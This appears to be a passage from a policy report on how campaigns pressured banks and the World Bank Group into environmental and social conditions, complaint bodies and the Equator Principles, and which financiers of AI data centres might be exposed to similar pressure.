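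A bank whose reputation was worse by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) held 3.5% less in customers' current accounts, or about €9 million less in each département. A seminar notice from EIEE (2025), a European research institute on economics and the environment, gives 2% for the period after February 2017, so the estimate may be coming down as the work develops.

From that date, a French law made the new bank handle all the paperwork when a customer moved an account. Most of the effect appears after the law came into force. This fits the acceptance rule, since easier switching raises both q and L. Customers in richer, better-educated and greener départements had started to leave earlier. *Climate-Conscious Bank Customers* (Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier, 2026), the latest version of the paper, keeps the finding about switching.

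Two of the weaker results are less encouraging for campaigners. Good publicity had no significant effect on deposits, so a bank that gives in can hope to stop the bad publicity but shouldn't expect to gain customers. Customers also showed no detectable reaction to criticism on social issues such as human rights abuses and money laundering (71 cases), or on environmental issues other than climate (46 cases). With so few cases, the study could have missed an effect. The result still matters here because a campaign about what an intelligence agency does with rented computers resembles a human rights campaign more than a climate one.

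### Guns, and who pays for the pressure

After a gunman killed students at a Florida school in 2018, activists publicized which banks lent to the gun industry. Annual deposit growth at those banks fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 7.2%. The slowdown came to about $2.1 billion a year per bank, while the average bank had lent the gun industry $103 million. On these figures, a bank seems to have much more to lose by keeping gun makers as clients than by dropping them.

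Whether a bank gained by dropping gun makers depended on where its customers lived. *Politically Polarized Depositors* (Jeung, 2026) found that withdrawals were larger in markets that leaned Democratic. A bank with mostly Republican customers might have lost more by dropping the gun makers than by keeping them. Jeung also found that large banks that lent to gun makers coped well, but small ones made significantly fewer of the loans that count towards their legal duty to serve poorer neighbourhoods, so some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with guns.

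### Whether the pressure produced a binding term

None of these studies shows that a bank gave in to the threat. They measure only the threat itself, which is L and q in the rule. Homanen explicitly leaves the effect on banks' behaviour to later research. Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier found that banks with a browner reputation charged slightly less for mortgages, apparently because fewer people wanted to borrow from them, but this doesn't show how those banks treated oil companies.

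A proper test would compare the loan agreements of banks that had faced a campaign with those of similar banks that hadn't, and look for new covenants. The work by Amiram and colleagues on banks that joined the Equator Principles comes closest, but banks join for reasons other than protests. The known responses to the Dakota Access campaign were sales, statements and one broken promise. A researcher who studied that campaign argues in Scholars Strategy Network's *Socially Responsible Investment is Also Financially Responsible* that banks will never adjust their investments adequately without regulation. The evidence doesn't justify "never", but there is still no example to support the claim that depositors alone can win an enforceable condition.

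### Which AI financiers are most exposed

No comparable study of banks that lend to AI projects appears to exist, so the best available guide is past campaigns over pipelines, coal and guns. In those campaigns, the lenders that lost deposits depended on many people who knew the bank's name, cared about the issue and could easily move their money.

Consumer banks fit that description best. Of the seven banks that press reports name behind the Texas and Wisconsin data centres, five (MUFG, Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Sumitomo Mitsui and Société Générale) also lent to the Dakota Access project. BNP Paribas and Société Générale were the two banks that French groups criticised most often over climate change, so those groups already have experience campaigning against them. MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui are harder to pressure, since most of their depositors are in Japan and may not care much about a data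 centre being built in Texas.

A bank with a small share of a loan loses little money by giving it up. If it holds $500 million of the debt and earns one percentage point on it (these figures are also invented), the loan brings in $5 million a year, which is little reason to accept trouble across its whole branch network. But the bank can't impose a condition on its own, so pressing it will probably just lead it to sell its share. The lead banks have more say over the terms, though they also earn more from the deal and want the borrower's next one, which raises C. The most promising target is therefore a lead bank with millions of ordinary customers, and JPMorgan is the obvious example.

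Private-credit funds should be much less exposed. They have no depositors, and their money comes largely from insurers, pension funds and other institutions, which often commit it for years. Few members of the public could name one. Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier left out campaigns that named Amundi or Natixis, two large French asset managers owned by banks, but not their parent banks, because most bank customers had never heard of the asset managers.

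Campaigners can still press the institutions that supply a fund's money. Seattle ended its business with Wells Fargo during the Dakota Access protests, and a city or public pension fund could also decline to invest in the next private-credit fund. Activists have long used such indirect pressure. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how they pressed companies through suppliers and distributors when targeting the companies directly was too costly. This approach is slower than pressuring a bank with account closures, because it works mainly when a fund is raising new money.

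Compute providers vary more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are household names, but their cloud customers are mainly businesses and governments, for which switching providers can be slow and expensive. Those customers are in roughly the position of French depositors before 2017. A specialist such as CoreWeave has even less reason to fear losing customers if it refuses a safety condition. Its customers include the AI developers that the condition would restrict, so they are more likely to leave if it accepts. CoreWeave's lenders may be easier to influence.

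A campaign that succeeds against consumer banks could therefore push AI borrowing towards private credit. Timing may also matter as much as the choice of target. Ongena's *Climate Change and Bank Deposits* finds that deposit growth at US banks that campaigners had named for financing fossil fuels weakened after unusually warm spells, apparently because the heat made people think about the climate. A campaign about the behaviour of AI models might likewise have little effect on deposits until a model does something that ordinary bank customers notice.

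## How campaigns won conditions and a right to complain at the World Bank

The World Bank answers to the governments that own it, not to depositors. Representatives of those governments sit on its board of executive directors and approve its loans. The United States is the largest shareholder. About every three years, richer countries also put new money into the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, and Congress must approve the American share. Between 1983 and 1993, campaigners used the Bank's dependence on these governments to win rules on environmental assessment and then an office where people harmed by a project could complain.

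### A road into the Amazon

In 1981 the Bank began lending Brazil more than $400 million for Polonoroeste, a programme to pave about 1,500 kilometres of highway into the north-western Amazon and settle farmers along it. The loans came with promises to protect forest reserves and Indigenous land. Brazil paved the road quickly but did much less to protect the reserves. Settlers arrived in large numbers, cleared forest and moved onto land where Indigenous people lived.

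Before the Bank approved the loans for Polonoroeste, David Price, an anthropologist it had hired as a consultant, warned it that the programme endangered the Nambiquara people. Environmental lawyers in Washington, notably Bruce Rich of the Natural Resources Defense Council, later collected evidence from researchers in Brazil and elsewhere and presented it at congressional hearings. In October 1984, groups from several countries wrote to the Bank's president. Senator Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican, thought the Bank's reply was dismissive, and the Bank could not easily ignore him because he chaired the subcommittee that handled US money for it. In March 1985, the Bank suspended payments to Polonoroeste.

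The Bank lifted the suspension later that year, after Brazil had taken steps to protect Indigenous land. Brazil had finished paving the highway before the suspension began, so the Bank was withholding money for the rest of the programme and could no longer affect the road.

Without the campaign, the Bank would probably have kept paying, since its staff had known about the problems for years and hadn't stopped the payments. The loans had included the conditions from the start. The campaigners gave the Bank a reason to enforce them, but they needed a senator's help to do it.

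### A condition on the American vote

Kasten could press the Bank because he chaired the right subcommittee and happened to care. US environmental groups wanted pressure that didn't depend on one senator, so they lobbied Congress for a law. They got one in December 1989, the Pelosi Amendment, named after Representative Nancy Pelosi of California.

The amendment bars the American executive director from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an environmental assessment for at least 120 days. Affected people and local groups must also be able to see the assessment or a summary of it. Congress gave the development banks two years to prepare before the rule took effect.

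The amendment binds the US government, not the Bank. The United States had less than a fifth of the votes, so its director couldn't block an ordinary loan alone. But the Bank didn't like losing its largest shareholder's vote, and a borrower that wanted that vote had to produce its assessment four months early.

The Bank would probably have required some assessments anyway. It issued its first policy on them in October 1989, two months before the amendment became law, though Congress had already been pressing it for six years. It is less likely that the Bank would have published the assessments before the vote, when people near a planned dam could still object.

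### The Narmada dam

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals, on the Narmada river in the state of Gujarat. The reservoir would flood villages in three states. A local movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan ("Save the Narmada Movement"), first demanded fair resettlement. When it concluded that this was impossible, it demanded an end to the dam.

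The movement had little success with the Indian government, so it went abroad. Medha Patkar, its best-known leader, testified before a US congressional subcommittee in 1989, with help from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American group. Japanese groups campaigned in Tokyo, and in 1990 Japan stopped funding the dam's turbines. Keck and Sikkink later described this route as a "boomerang". In early 1991, after a long protest march and a hunger strike by Patkar and others, the Bank's president agreed to an independent review, the first the Bank had commissioned of a project it was still financing.

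Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led the review. His team reported in June 1992 that the reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people and that India couldn't resettle them properly under the circumstances at the time. The team also found that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project.

The Bank's management proposed to continue, and in October 1992 the board agreed, although directors from the United States, Germany, Japan and several other countries were opposed. But the board gave India about six months to complete a list of steps. In March 1993, just before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $170 million.

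Without the movement, the Bank would almost certainly have paid out the whole loan. After losing the Bank's money, India kept building the dam with its own, and the Bank could no longer hold it to a resettlement plan. The Indian Supreme Court did halt construction for several years in the 1990s, after the movement sued, but India eventually finished the dam and inaugurated it in 2017.

### Congress and the Inspection Panel

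The Narmada campaign changed the Bank more than the dam. The Morse review had shown that the Bank could break its own policies for years without its board knowing. In another 1992 review, a senior Bank official rated more than a third of recently completed projects unsatisfactory and criticised staff for caring more about getting loans approved than about how the projects turned out.

Lawyers at the Environmental Defense Fund and the Center for International Environmental Law drafted a proposal for an independent body to hear complaints. They took it to Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorise the next US contribution to IDA. Frank told the Bank he would not support the contribution unless it created such a body and published more of its documents. Congress then authorised two years of contributions instead of the usual three,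 so it could judge the Bank's progress before approving the third year.

In September 1993 the board voted to create the Inspection Panel, which has three members and opened in 1994. Several executive directors had already suggested an inspection unit, so the Bank might well have created one even if Congress had done nothing. That unit would probably have been internal and worked for the board, and outsiders would have had no right to file complaints.

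The threat to cut IDA's funding was blunt, because it would have taken money from the world's poorest countries, most of which had nothing to do with the Narmada. It worked because the Bank's managers needed the money and Frank could say exactly what would release it. This fits Nielson and Tierney's account of why public lenders change course. Private banks, unlike IDA, don't have to request public money every three years.

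People affected by World Bank projects seem to agree that the communities those projects harmed deserve the credit for the Panel. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), by a campaigner at the German group Urgewald with a doctorate on the Panel, calls it a concession that these communities extracted. That account is fair but incomplete, because the communities also needed a congressman who controlled part of the Bank's budget.

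The first complaint, from Nepal in October 1994, concerned Arun III, a large planned dam. The Panel found problems with the Bank's compliance, and in August 1995 the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew its support. Nepal had no other lender ready, so the dam didn't go ahead then.

### The Pangue dam and the Ombudsman

The Panel could examine only the Bank's loans to governments. In 1992 and 1993, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), the Bank Group considered covering its private-sector work too, but it left out the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to and invests in companies.

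In Chile, the IFC was helping finance Pangue, a private dam on the Biobío river, where the Indigenous Pehuenche people lived. A Chilean group, Grupo de Acción por el Biobío, filed a complaint with the Panel in 1995. The Panel had to reject it because the money came from the IFC. The group and its allies in Washington kept pressing, and Wolfensohn asked Jay Hair, a former head of the National Wildlife Federation, to review the project. Hair's 1997 report sharply criticized the IFC, which released it with long passages removed.

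That year the IFC threatened to declare the dam's owner in default over its environmental obligations. The owner instead borrowed from a commercial bank and repaid the IFC early, which ended the IFC's conditions even though the dam remained. Although a bank commits to a loan for years, the borrower can usually repay it early if another lender will refinance it.

In 1999 the Bank Group set up the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) to handle complaints about the IFC and MIGA, the Group's insurer of private investments. The Bank Group had been discussing the gap since before Pangue, so it might eventually have set up such an office anyway. The Chilean complaint was an actual case of people going to the Panel and learning that nobody was allowed to hear them.

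### How a complaint works

Suppose the Bank is lending a government money for a dam, and villagers upstream expect to lose their fields without proper compensation. To complain to the Panel, at least two of them must file together. They must be in the area the project affects and argue that the Bank has broken its own policies, and that this has seriously harmed them or is likely to. They must first have complained to the Bank's staff and found the response inadequate.

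A local organisation can file a complaint for affected villagers. A foreign one can do so only in exceptional cases, when the villagers have no suitable local representative. In 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet, based in Washington, complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about a plan to resettle farmers in a traditionally Tibetan area of western China. Local people couldn't safely complain themselves. The Bank's board avoided ruling on whether the group was eligible by ordering an investigation on its own authority. The Panel's report was damning, and China withdrew its request for the Bank to fund the resettlement and said it would pay for it itself.

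The villagers can file a complaint before the board has approved the loan, and until 15 months after the project closes, according to Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve*. Filing early is more useful because the Bank can still change the project's design and hasn't yet paid out any of the loan.

Once the Panel registers the complaint, the Bank's management has 21 working days to respond. The Panel then has about the same time to decide whether the villagers are eligible and whether to recommend an investigation, and it usually visits them. The board has to authorise the investigation. If it does, a separate dispute service, which began work in 2021, has 30 working days to offer mediation. If the villagers and the government accept, they have a year to reach an agreement, and the service can extend that deadline to 18 months. If they don't agree, the case goes back to the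 Panel.

The Panel investigates the Bank, not the government building the dam. It reports whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether this contributed to harm. Management replies with an action plan, and the board decides whether to approve it. The Panel can't recommend a remedy. It has only a limited mandate to check whether the Bank carries out the plan, which makes it weaker than its counterparts at other development banks.

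The CAO's rules are simpler. Someone affected by an IFC project can complain, or authorise a representative to do so, without first going through the IFC.

| | Inspection Panel | Compliance Advisor Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Bank loans to governments | IFC investments, MIGA guarantees |
| Who can start a case | Two or more affected people, or the board | Affected people, or the CAO itself |
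| Complain to staff first? | Yes | No |
| Who approves an investigation | The board | The CAO |
| Can recommend repairs? | No | Yes |
| Checks that repairs happen? | Within limits | Yes |
| Open cases, financial year 2026 | 10 | 46 |
| Budget, financial year 2026 | $5.4 million | $15.2 million |

The CAO also mediates disputes, so a fair comparison adds the Bank's dispute service, which had four open cases and a budget of $4.8 million, to the Panel. The CAO was still handling more than three times as many cases as the two together, with about one and a half times the money. The Task Force, which the boards had hired to advise on merging the three bodies, warned against reading much into cost per case because the work differs. But it said the Panel's rules made access harder than at the CAO.

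Both bodies require a link between the complainant and a project, which people harmed by something without a location can rarely show. Even harm that crosses a border can lead to disputes. In a recent case the Task Force mentions, management challenged the Panel's decision to accept a complaint about such harm, and the dispute went to the board.

Many people who are eligible to complain never do. Borrowers and IFC clients don't have to tell them that either body exists, and some of these people may not know that the Bank is involved. Filing can also be dangerous. When the Philippine Movement for Climate Justice filed a complaint about coal plants in the Philippines, it attached written authorisations from the communities it represented and asked the CAO to keep the complainants' names confidential.

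### What complaints have achieved

By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six a year for a bank that lends worldwide. Fifty-two of the complaints came from Africa. Complainants typically said that the Bank had failed to consult them, assess a project's effects properly or follow its rules on resettlement.

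The best figures on results cover the Panel, the CAO and similar bodies together. *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (Accountability Counsel, 2025) reports on a study of all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 bodies through 2022. Only 15% led to any identifiable commitment to act. Accountability Counsel helps communities bring these complaints, so it has an interest in improving the system but little reason to make complaining look pointless.

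A chart headed *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?* shows where complaints fail. Of 1,897 closed complaints, 710 were eligible. Of those, 495 produced an investigation report or a negotiated agreement, 260 led to commitments, and 155, about 8% of all closed complaints, led to action to repair harm.

Most complaints (63%) are found ineligible at the start. Some of those would have failed under any sensible rules, for example because the bank wasn't financing the project. Among complaints that got as far as a report or an agreement, just over half produced a commitment and about 31% produced remedial action. A community with an eligible complaint therefore has a much better chance than the overall 8%, though still a poor one.

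People who go through mediation seem fairly content with it. According to the Task Force, community members and companies rated the process and its results at about 7 to 8 out of 10 in the CAO's surveys, which covered 23 mediated cases between 2017 and 2024. Non-governmental organisations that had complained gave lower scores, roughly 5 to 7. The surveys leave out everyone whose complaint failed before reaching mediation.

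Counting repairs also misses harm that complaints prevent. For people whose village is about to be flooded, delaying the project may be worth more than compensation later. *Beyond Remedies* (Gutiérrez and Berry, 2026) describes cases in which complaint bodies helped delay, suspend or end projects that threatened communities. The cases were chosen to show that this can happen, so the article doesn't measure how often it does.

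A complaint may also affect which projects the Bank funds later. In *Accountability in Global Governance* (2015), the political scientist Mark Buntaine found that the Bank became less likely to approve environmentally risky projects in countries where civil-society groups had brought claims to the Panel. A plausible reason is that an investigation is slow and embarrassing, so staff avoid projects that could lead to another.

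This is good evidence that the Panel has an effect beyond its own cases, but weaker evidence that it makes projects safer. If the Bank avoids a risky dam and the government builds it with money from elsewhere, the villagers may end up with no safeguards, as happened on the Narmada. Countries where people file complaints also differ from other countries. They tend to have active civil-society groups, for instance, and their governments might have asked for fewer risky loans anyway.

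Kelebogile Zvobgo and Benjamin Graham went further in the title of their 2020 study of the Panel, *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*. "Enforcer" overstates the Panel's power, because it can't order anyone to do anything. The Panel checks whether the Bank followed its own policies, which protect people from some abuses, such as eviction without compensation, but don't cover human rights in general. The board comes closer to being an enforcer, because it can make management act on the Panel's findings, though it can also decline to.

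### Suing the IFC

Until 2019, people who got no result from the CAO had few other options, because international organisations had long had near-complete immunity from lawsuits in US courts. Complaint bodies help the Bank defend its immunity. The Task Force lists support for the institutions' legal immunities among the benefits of these bodies, and Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a civil-society statement, says that people who ask why the Bank is immune are pointed to the Panel and the CAO.

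*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* tested the immunity. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat. The loan agreement required the borrower to follow an environmental and social plan, and the IFC could withdraw its support if the borrower didn't. Nearby fishermen and farmers complained to the CAO that the plant had ruined their fishing grounds and contaminated their water. The CAO found in 2013 that the IFC had failed to supervise the project properly, but the IFC's management rejected much of the finding.

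In 2015 Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, and others sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. They claimed negligence and nuisance, among other things, and argued that they were entitled to enforce the loan agreement because its environmental terms were meant to benefit them. If a court had accepted that last claim, people living near other projects, including ones the World Bank had not financed, might have tried to enforce covenants that a lender had ignored.

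The lower courts dismissed the case, ruling that the IFC was immune. In February 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to one. A 1945 law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was nearly absolute, but Congress had since allowed people to sue foreign governments over commercial activity. The Court held that the law gives international organisations the immunity foreign governments have today, so people could sue them over commercial activity too.

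The lawsuit still had to be based on commercial activity with enough connection to the United States, as the rule for foreign governments requires. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it again in 2020. The IFC had made its decisions about the loan in Washington, but the court held that the core of the complaint was the damage the plant did in India and the failure to prevent it there. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

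No court decided whether the IFC had been negligent or whether the fishermen could enforce the loan agreement. The fishermen established that the IFC can be sued, but they lost their case because of where the harm took place. Since nearly all IFC projects are outside the United States, the same argument will defeat most similar suits, though some may survive if the plaintiffs can point to more conduct in America. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore greater than it was before 2019, but still small.

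### Findings without repair

For people living near a project, the most serious criticism of the complaint bodies is that residents can win a complaint and still get nothing. A Philippine case that has run for nine years shows how this can happen.

The IFC began investing in Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, a large Philippine bank, in 2011. The bank then financed ten coal-fired power plants and committed to an eleventh, according to the CAO (2025). In October 2017, communities near existing and planned plants complained of displacement and damage to their health. They argued that the IFC had let the bank finance the plants without applying the IFC's environmental and social requirements, the Performance Standards. Inclusive Development International, which helped the communities, says in *The Philippines* that 19 communities took part and that the bank had received $228 million from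 the IFC.

The CAO investigated and found that the IFC had not complied with its own policies. The IFC says its board approved an action plan in April 2022. The IFC paid for a large assessment of the harm but didn't publish the results or announce any plans to repair the harm it found. *IFC response to problematic Philippine investment lacking, says watchdog* (Saldinger, 2025) reported that in January 2025 the CAO concluded the IFC had not shown that it had carried out its plan effectively. Later in 2025 the IFC sold its remaining shares in the bank.

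Part of the difficulty is that the IFC put money into a bank, which financed the power companies that built the plants. The IFC had no contract with those companies, much as the banks behind the Texas data centres have none with OpenAI. When it sold its shares in the bank, it also lost what influence it had there. The Task Force found that the CAO achieves least in cases like this, after the IFC has left or when it has little leverage over the client.

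The IFC can still spend its own money, and the communities are now asking it to. BankTrack, which monitors what banks finance, lists a 7 October 2026 statement from Inclusive Development International in which the communities demand that the World Bank put $39 million of "toxic returns" into remedy for affected people. That is about 17% of the $228 million that Inclusive Development International says the IFC supplied. Asking for returns makes it harder for the IFC to argue that it has lost its leverage, because it can give up money it has already received without anyone else's cooperation.

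The IFC now has a policy on the subject, its 2025 Interim Approach to Remedial Action, which it is still piloting. The World Bank Accountability Mechanism's *Reporting Accountability* (2026) describes the policy as the first of its kind at any development finance institution. Together with the IFC's 2024 policy on exiting investments responsibly, it at least gives complainants a text to cite when the IFC says that repair is the client's job. But the Philippine campaigners complain that the 2025 policy doesn't apply to earlier cases such as theirs, according to HRonlinePH's *Delaying justice for 7 years won't wash away your accountability* (2025).

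In 2024, after a CAO investigation into child sexual abuse at schools run by Bridge International Academies in Kenya, the IFC agreed to pay for support for survivors, even though it had already sold its stake in the company. The IFC can therefore repair harm after selling its stake in a company, if its board wants it to.

The board made the opposite decision in a case from Cambodia. Eighteen borrowers had complained in 2022 about lenders that the IFC supported. They reported losing land and going hungry to repay small loans they couldn't afford. The CAO found that the IFC had broken its own policies in its investments in six lenders. It disagreed with IFC management's argument that the IFC's environmental and social rules covered what borrowers did with the money, while a separate set of principles covered how lenders made and collected the loans.

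In June 2026 the board sided with management and declared that the IFC had broken no policy, but it approved a plan to help the 18 complainants use complaint procedures in Cambodia. It also suspended the CAO's other open cases about consumer protection in microfinance and barred new ones, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) called the decision a blow to accountability for millions of indebted borrowers.

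The board may have been right about what its own policy means, but its decision exposed a weakness in every right described here. The board created the CAO, decides what the CAO's findings mean, and can stop it from hearing a whole class of complaint. Statutes can change too, but only through a legislature, in public. Cambodian borrowers have no vote on the IFC's board and no court to appeal to.

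On 8 June 2026 the boards approved merging the Panel, the dispute service and the CAO into one body that will report directly to them, according to the World Bank (2026). The existing bodies will keep operating under their current rules until the merger. The boards promised that the new complaints policy would follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning that it shouldn't weaken existing protections.

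They approved the merger before anyone had written that policy, so it is not yet clear whether complainants will gain or lose. They would gain if the new body adopted the CAO's access rules and the Panel's more generous time limits, but lose if every investigation needed the board's approval, as the Panel's now do. The Bank Information Center has urged the new body to adopt the Panel's time limits. According to the Bretton Woods Project, more than 50 civil-society groups have asked to help choose the new body's head, since the CAO's policy already lets civil society help choose the CAO's head.

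## How private banks came to share a standard: the Equator Principles

During the 1990s, many developing countries privatised power plants, roads and ports, and the World Bank cut back its lending for such projects. Western commercial banks took over much of the financing. The rules and complaint offices that campaigners had won at the World Bank didn't cover these banks, so campaigners began to pressure them directly.

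At first, campaigners put pressure on one bank at a time. In 1997 the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth criticised ABN Amro, a large Dutch bank, for financing a gold and copper mine in West Papua. It later joined Greenpeace in a campaign over palm-oil plantations in Indonesia, and ABN Amro and four other Dutch lenders wrote forestry policies. *The structuration of issue-based fields*, O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer's history of the Equator Principles, reports that many campaigners believe the pressure led to these policies. The history relies on 28 interviews, mostly with bankers and campaigners, who all had some interest in how people remember these events.

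### The campaign against Citigroup

In April 2000 Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group in San Francisco, wrote to Citigroup asking it to stop funding projects that extracted fossil fuels or destroyed forests. Citigroup was the world's largest project-finance bank, according to *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (A)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004). It also had millions of ordinary customers. A RAN campaigner told The Dominion (2004) that the group "saw vulnerability in Citigroup's desire to be the best-known consumer bank".

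Citigroup agreed to meet RAN within weeks, but for two years the meetings led to no decisions. Meanwhile, students cut up their Citigroup credit cards, carol singers sang "Oil Wells" outside the bank's headquarters, and in April 2001 people protested in 12 countries, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup*. In the second part of their case study, Baron and Yurday describe this period as a low point, when RAN was still meeting staff who had little authority.

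RAN made more progress from the summer of 2002. Citigroup was facing criticism over its dealings with Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after an accounting fraud, and over Jack Grubman, a star analyst at the bank. By the spring of 2003, activists were canvassing the home town of Citigroup's chief executive, Sandy Weill. That April, RAN launched advertisements urging customers to destroy their Citigroup cards. *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* (Lobe, 2003) reports that the two sides called a ceasefire a week later.

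The earlier years of campaigning explain the Equator Principles better than the advertisements do, because the dates don't fit the advertisements. Banks had started discussing a shared code in October 2002, and ABN Amro, not Citigroup, had asked for the meeting. A draft was already public by the time of the ceasefire, according to *Citigroup's statement re Rainforest Action Network & the environment* (2003), a joint press release. Campaigners had targeted all four banks that led the drafting, and all four later acknowledged that this had made them look harder at their project lending.

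The advertisements may have had more effect on what Citigroup did next. In January 2004 it adopted a policy it had developed with RAN. According to Mines and Communities, the policy went beyond the Equator Principles by covering climate change, illegal logging and the participation of affected communities. RAN then ended its campaign.

But the policy was only a pledge. If Citigroup broke it, RAN could start another campaign but had no contract to enforce. In March 2011 RAN complained that Citigroup wasn't keeping its promise and had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industries the year before.

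### What campaigners asked for and what banks wrote

In January 2003, a coalition that included RAN, Friends of the Earth and WWF-UK published the *Collevecchio Declaration on Financial Institutions and Sustainability*, a list of demands for the whole financial sector. A RAN campaigner told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that the campaigners wanted to set out their own goals before the banks settled on easier ones. More than 200 organisations endorsed the declaration.

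The coalition asked financial institutions for six commitments: to sustainability, "do no harm", responsibility, accountability, transparency, and markets and governance that support sustainability. Its more ambitious demands were for banks to measure the harm from all their lending, investing, underwriting and advising, pay for costs that would otherwise fall on communities, and respect a community's right to refuse a project. It also wanted banks to support regulation, because it thought voluntary measures weren't enough.

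The banks were already working on something narrower, a common approach to environmental risk. ABN Amro had asked the IFC for help with it, and nine banks met in London in October 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil project lending faces new environmental litmus test*. ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and the German bank WestLB led the work. They considered covering only oil and gas but decided to include every industry. In April 2003, 17 banks met in Düsseldorf to work on the text and invited six of the IFC's environmental staff, according to IJGlobal's *Drawing the line*.

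Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles on 4 June 2003. They had underwritten about 30% of the world's syndicated project loans the year before, according to the IFC (2003). They promised to apply the principles to projects costing $50 million or more. The banks based the principles on IFC and World Bank policies, so rules that campaigners had helped win at the World Bank Group reached lenders that didn't need money from Congress.

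The banks accepted only part of what the coalition had asked for. They agreed to sort projects by risk, assess the riskier ones and write conditions into the loans. But they did this only for project finance, which made up less than 5% of commercial banks' activity. They didn't give communities a veto or promise to pay for harm. In a response published by Global Policy Forum, campaign groups also objected that the code didn't commit banks to keep improving their whole portfolios.

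There was also no penalty for ignoring the code. Peter Woicke, who ran the IFC, told IJGlobal that "the public arena will be the judge", though he thought the banks would eventually need some kind of auditor. The banks had kept the code loose on purpose. A British banker told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that the banks would never have launched it if they had insisted on formal governance and legal obligations. He may well have been right about 2003, but that doesn't explain why the code is still so loose more than twenty years later.

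### Why banks wanted their rivals to join

A bank that sets conditions alone can lose the borrower to a rival, but the borrower gains nothing by switching if every bank sets the same conditions. Bankers described this use of shared conditions to O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer as levelling the playing field.

*The Equator Principles: A Step towards Sustainability?* (2005) considers whether the code evened out competition between banks that faced different risks to their reputations. Citigroup had reason to fear a campaign among its card holders, while a bank unknown to the public could finance a controversial dam with much less trouble. By getting that bank to sign the code too, Citigroup could accept conditions without losing as much business to its competitor.

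Ten banks with 30% of the market couldn't prevent undercutting alone, but loan syndication made it harder. A typical project loan had 10 to 15 lenders, and a bank that had adopted the code was supposed to lend only if the project complied, so a borrower that wanted even one such bank had to comply. If 30% of all lenders had joined and a borrower picked 12 lenders at random, the chance of picking no members would be 0.7 to the twelfth power, or about 1.4%. Borrowers don't pick at random, and a determined one could look for 12 non-members, but it would have to do without some of the largest and most experienced project lenders.

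The code spread quickly. By late 2005, members were reportedly arranging more than 70% of project-finance deals. A French banker whose bank joined later said that anyone who wanted to syndicate a project loan now had to think about the code.

Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, tested whether banks' lending partners influenced them to join the Equator Principles. They used 18,729 collaborations between institutions that funded projects from 2003 to 2014. Institutions under the most peer pressure from members were 33% more likely to join. Similarity may explain some of this, since banks that lend together often have the same kinds of clients and critics. Public campaigns also made institutions more likely to join, although particularly large institutions seemed unaffected. That is surprising after the Citigroup campaign, but the large banks most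 sensitive to public pressure may have already joined at the launch.

Peer pressure also brought in banks with little interest in following the code. Some had no project-finance business, and others kept financing projects that the more active members thought questionable. Campaigners called them free riders. BankTrack, which the campaign groups had formed in 2004, assessed the banks that had joined before 2007 and found 40% didn't meet the minimum reporting requirements. The members then made reporting a condition of membership, and by 2008 most were meeting the minimum.

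### What the code covers

Members have revised the code three times. In 2006 they lowered the project-finance threshold from $50 million to $10 million, and in 2013 they extended the code to cover some corporate loans. The Equator Principles website lists the current thresholds.

| Type of finance | When a member must apply the code |
|---|---|
| Advice on project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
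| Project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Corporate loan for a project | Most of the loan is for one project that the client controls, the whole loan and the bank's own commitment are each at least $50 million, and the loan lasts at least two years |
| Bridge loan (temporary finance) | The loan lasts less than two years, and the borrower plans to replace it with one of the two kinds of loan above |
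| Refinancing or buying a project | Banks originally financed the project under the code, its scale and scope haven't materially changed, and it isn't finished |

The bank puts each project in one of three risk categories. Category A projects could do the most serious harm and face the strictest requirements. Category B projects could do milder harm, usually near the site and mostly reversible. Category C projects carry little or no risk of harm, and their borrowers have to do very little. Because the bank chooses the category itself, it may be tempted to choose a lower-risk one to save its client time and money.

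The requirements also depend on the country. The members presume that laws and institutions protect people adequately in 35 "Designated Countries," including the United States. A country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and is on the World Bank's high-income list. The members don't check how well it actually protects people. In Designated Countries, banks mainly check whether a project complies with local law. Elsewhere they apply the IFC Performance Standards.

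Much of the money behind AI falls outside the code:

- Bonds, such as those that Related Digital decided to issue for its Michigan campus.
- General corporate loans, if most of the money isn't for a single project.
- Corporate loans for a project if the member's own commitment is below $50 million.
- Refinancing of a data centre that is already finished.
- Loans from banks or private-credit funds that haven't joined.

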